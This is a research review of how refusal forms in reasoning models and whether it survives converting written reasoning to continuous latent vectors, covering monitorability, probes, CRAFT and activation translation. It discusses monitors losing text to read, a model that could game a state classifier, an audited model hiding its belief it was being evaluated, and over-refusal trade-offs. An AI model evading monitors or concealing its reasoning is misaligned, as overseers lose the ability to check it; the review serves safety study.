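Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe how Coconut is trained in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The training data contains questions, written reasoning steps and answers, and the model first learns to write out every step. Stage k of training then replaces the first k steps with k × c vectors, called continuous thoughts, where c is the number of vectors per removed step. Each thought is the model's last internal state from the position before it. Computing n thoughts therefore takes n passes, one after another, and predicting the remaining text takes one more.

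The loss covers only that remaining text. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at stage k, averaged over the training examples, as

−log P(s_{k+1}, …, s_M | h_k, x)

where x is the question, s_1 to s_M are the written steps and h_k is the continuous thought that stands in for the first k. The words of the final answer count in the same way. By the last stage, no written steps are left and only the answer contributes to the loss.

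Suppose a developer applied this to a refusal, with c = 1. The user asks for help with a burglary, and the written reasoning has three steps: the user wants to enter a house without permission, the safety policy forbids such help, and the model should decline. At stage 1, a vector replaces the first step, and the model still writes the other two. At stage 3, vectors replace all three steps, and the model writes only "I can't help with that."

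The loss does not require the second vector to represent the policy. Hao and colleagues point out that the method trains a vector to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced. If the request alone is enough to predict the refusal, the vectors could contain almost anything.

Replacing written reasoning with vectors affects some safety methods more than others. The method that Yuan and colleagues describe trains a model to reproduce written reasoning about a policy, but by the last stage no written reasoning is left to train on. A monitor that reads the reasoning also has no text to check. Training on the final answer still works, and it also shapes the vectors, because the whole chain is differentiable and the error signal passes back through every vector.

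The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no refusal training. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied the same staged method to instruction-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one pass through the data per stage. Such models often have refusal training, which the conversion could weaken.

### How much the written words decide

The best available evidence comes from models that still reason in words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models on 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model generated five chains of thought per request and five answers after each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). If the reasoning affects whether a model refuses, scores should vary less among answers that follow the same chain than among all the model's answers to that request.

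| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread fell in all four models, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact. If one answer in 25 gives full help by chance, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within groups of five is only 0.08, because four of the groups contain no variation. This effect could explain a good part of the fall in the first three models, but not the fifteenfold fall in GPT-OSS-20B.

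Results for individual requests are more convincing. For one request about identity theft, three of the five pieces of reasoning sampled from R1-Distill-Llama-8B led to a refusal every time, and the other two led to full help every time. The request and the weights were the same, so the sampled words must have made the difference.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning, before it had written anything meaningful. Across four open models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.948, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on refused and answered requests) was between 76.3% and 87.8%. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the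 internal state. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

These results are compatible because the probe mainly distinguishes one request from another, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different reasoning for the same request. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, 800 each had the same outcome whatever the reasoning, and the outcome of the other 200 depended on the written reasoning. A perfect predictor that used only the request would be right about the 800 and, by chance, half of the 200. Its accuracy would be 90%, even though the written reasoning determined the outcome in a fifth of the cases.

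The refusal direction also seems to have less control over refusal in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed it from all four models, harmful compliance rose in each, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original level.

### The beginning, middle and end of the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests per model on which the reasoning clearly decided the outcome. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00, and the same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have picked up the same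 associations from it.

The outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which its developers trained to reason about safety policies. The two models also differ in size and architecture, so training may not explain the difference.

Ri and colleagues found early commitment in GPT-OSS-20B too. They kept the first 20% of the reasoning, sampled eight answers and measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

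where q is the share of refusals. The value is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. On average it was below 0.2 in every model. But they used a broad set of requests, and many of those would probably get the same answer whatever the model wrote, which keeps disagreement low from the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded such requests, so the gradual pattern they saw may apply only to the minority where the reasoning decides.

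The end of the reasoning can also affect whether a model refuses. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to separate refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every position in the reasoning of several models. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

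Yin and colleagues interpret the stretch of high probe scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe's refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chats, so it could partly be detecting a harmful subject instead. Scores could then be high whenever the model is writing about something dangerous, even if it is not about to refuse.

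A measurement by Ri and colleagues supports this reading. They compared states from reasoning that ended in refusal with states from reasoning that ended in help. The two groups were easiest to tell apart at the beginning and end of the reasoning, and much harder to tell apart in the middle. The middle states should look similar if the model writes about the harm in both cases.

The drop affects behaviour. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads, the parts of an attention step that each move information between positions in their own way. Switching off about 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Two of the affected models had previously given harmful answers to 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests, so they could refuse many of the requests they had been answering.

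Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops worked nearly as well as using all 40,000. In one of these models, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% with the 700 examples and to 2.5% with the full set. But the main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

### Does written reasoning make models safer?

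Reasoning can change whether a model refuses a request without improving its refusals. Ri and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off, sampling 32 answers per request in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Among the rest, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answered more of both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

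Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that, in models with a large drop at the end, cutting the reasoning short and making them answer at once reduced the drop and increased refusals.

Much of what looks like deliberation also seems to have no effect. Ri and colleagues had language models mark each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusing, towards helping, or neither way. Between 15% and 34% of the samples switched sides at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from before each switch and 100 from after it. They found no statistically significant change in the refusal rate for 71% to 92% of switches. Most came when the model was already giving the same kind of answer at least 95% of the time.

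Training models to reason about safety gave mixed results in the same study. One method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another lowered GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had better results when they started from base models, where adding reasoning to the example refusals lowered both rates. Written safety reasoning may be more useful for teaching refusal than for deciding each case afterwards. If so, a developer could teach refusal with written reasoning before converting the model to continuous thoughts.

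The three studies agree that written reasoning can change whether a model refuses, that the start and end of the reasoning seem to matter more than the middle, and that longer reasoning is not reliably safer. They differ on how often the reasoning determines whether the model refuses, mostly because they used different requests. All three tested open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

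### Refusal after the words are gone

A model that reasons in words picks them partly at random, so the same request can lead to different reasoning and a different outcome. Coconut picks no words while it reasons in vectors, so the same request leads to the same thoughts. Converting a model to these continuous thoughts would therefore make it more consistent, but it could as easily help with a harmful request every time as refuse it.

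If refusal mostly forms near the end of the prompt, it could survive the conversion fairly well. But a Coconut model also has to switch back to words at a marker that ends its latent reasoning. A refusal signal could be lost there, as it was in the models Yin and colleagues studied, and there would be no written reasoning to show that the model had detected the harm.

Published refusal tests of continuous-thought models are hard to find. The closest safety evidence is in *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026), which found that probes on a 124-million-parameter model could detect misaligned latent reasoning even when the model's answers were acceptable. The probes were most accurate on the earliest vectors.

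Testing whether latent reasoning weakens refusal would not be difficult. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a safety-trained model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same harmless reasoning data, replacing the written steps with vectors in stages for only one copy. The copy that keeps its written steps is an essential control, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself. Comparing harmful compliance and over-refusal in the two copies after every stage would show whether any weakening comes from the fine-tuning or from removing the words.

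Another pair could be trained on data that includes refusals with written safety reasoning. If the model kept refusing as vectors replaced the written reasoning, researchers could remove the refusal direction from only those vectors and see whether the model stopped refusing. This would test whether the model had moved its safety reasoning into the vectors or had learned to refuse based on the prompt alone.

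### Training internal states as well as text

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a safety training method that rewards a model for its internal states as well as its words. Models trained with CRAFT still write out their reasoning, so the method is a partial precedent for safety training on continuous thoughts.

CRAFT takes the internal state at the last token of the reasoning and maps it to a shorter vector z. It first trains this map so that safe, unsafe and doubtful reasoning fall in different regions, with average positions μ_safe, μ_unsafe and μ_rethink. Reinforcement learning then uses three rewards. The state reward is

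α cos(z, μ_safe) − β cos(z, μ_unsafe) + γ cos(z, μ_rethink)

where α, β and γ are weights. The text reward is 2P − 1, where P is a judge's estimate that the answer is safe. The consistency reward is

1 − |p − P|

where p is a classifier's estimate of safety from z alone. It is highest when the internal state and the written answer get the same rating.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on two sets of harmful requests. The reasoning columns give the share of reasoning that GPT-4o judged harmful, and the answer columns give a harm score from 0 to 1.

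| Version | JailbreakBench, reasoning | JailbreakBench, answer | StrongREJECT, reasoning | StrongREJECT, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.429 |
| CRAFT | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.063 |
| CRAFT without text reward | 0.373 | 0.167 | 0.382 | 0.193 |
| CRAFT without state reward | 0.424 | 0.218 | 0.495 | 0.275 |
| CRAFT without consistency reward | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.296 |

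Removing either reward that uses internal states did more damage than removing the text reward. But every version still used some text, because the consistency reward also depends on the judge's rating of the answer. There is good evidence that rewards on internal states can supplement rewards on text, but weaker evidence that they could replace them.

The advantage over existing methods was also modest. IPO, which trains on corrected written steps, averaged 0.130 on the same tests, compared with 0.099 for CRAFT. The StrongREJECT score served both as CRAFT's text reward and as the measure of harm in answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well on StrongREJECT. Luo and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training because safety data alone caused over-refusal, but their main results do not include an over-refusal rate. Average performance on mathematics and coding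 tests improved from 0.569 to 0.602.

The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, training cannot settle on a model whose answers rate as safe while its internal states rate as clearly unsafe. One assumption is that the model can shift its final state slightly without changing its output. This exposes a weakness in the method, because such a model could earn the reward by moving its state to where the classifier rates it as safe and otherwise reasoning as before.

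Applying CRAFT to a continuous-thought model would raise another problem, because CRAFT's safe and unsafe regions come from labelled examples of written reasoning, and continuous thoughts have no text to label. Developers could label each chain of thoughts by the answer it leads to, but harmful reasoning that led to a safe answer would then count as safe, which is the failure CRAFT is meant to prevent.

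### The dispute over readable reasoning

One response is to keep models reasoning in words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Their argument is strongest for long, difficult tasks. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which puts some of the important reasoning in the text. Continuous thoughts remove that need because they carry intermediate results forward in vectors.

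The usual reply is that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The switches in stance that changed nothing are one example. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) adds another kind of evidence by testing how well people, GPT-4.1 and a simple probe could predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be safe. The probe, which used the model's internal states, did better than the people and GPT-4.1, who read the text, and it worked before the model had finished reasoning.

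Both sides can cite refusal as evidence, but it is an unusual test because deciding whether to help with a burglary takes little working memory, so a model doesn't need to write anything down first. Ri and colleagues cite studies of ordinary questions in which the final answer was often readable from the earliest states when the question was easy, and much less often when it was hard. Written reasoning about refusal may therefore have little effect on the decision, even if reasoning about a complicated plan does affect the result. Evidence from refusal weakens the case for using written reasoning to make safety decisions more than it weakens the case for monitoring that reasoning.

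The argument from difficulty is becoming somewhat weaker, however, even for models that reason in words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more reasoning without writing it out, fewer tasks require them to write. Keeping the text readable still preserves evidence that a continuous-thought model would lack, but developers can rely on it less than they could a year ago.

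### Translating internal states into text

If less of the reasoning appears in words, researchers can try to translate the internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic. One copy of the model under study turns an internal state into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so a description scores well only if it contains information about the state.

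The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that the researchers tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a test of finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators did better with the descriptions than with the alternatives.

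But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies learn together, so in principle they could converge on wording that reconstructs a state well but misleads a person. A vague or wrong description could also omit a detail that matters for safety but makes up only a small part of the state.

According to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

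A continuous thought is also an internal state, so a translator could in principle be trained on it. Coconut already allows two simpler checks, since researchers can stop the latent reasoning after any thought and have the model continue in words, or convert a thought into probabilities for the next word. Both show what the model would write next, which may differ from the information it used to get there. Hao and colleagues also found that one thought can hold several possible next steps, so a description that mentions only one could be accurate and still miss the step the model goes on to take.

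Researchers could test a translation more directly by intervening on the model. If the description of a thought mentions that a request is harmful, they could remove that part, reconstruct the vector from the rest and put it back into the model. If refusals then dropped much more than they do after an unrelated part is removed, the translation would have identified something the model uses.
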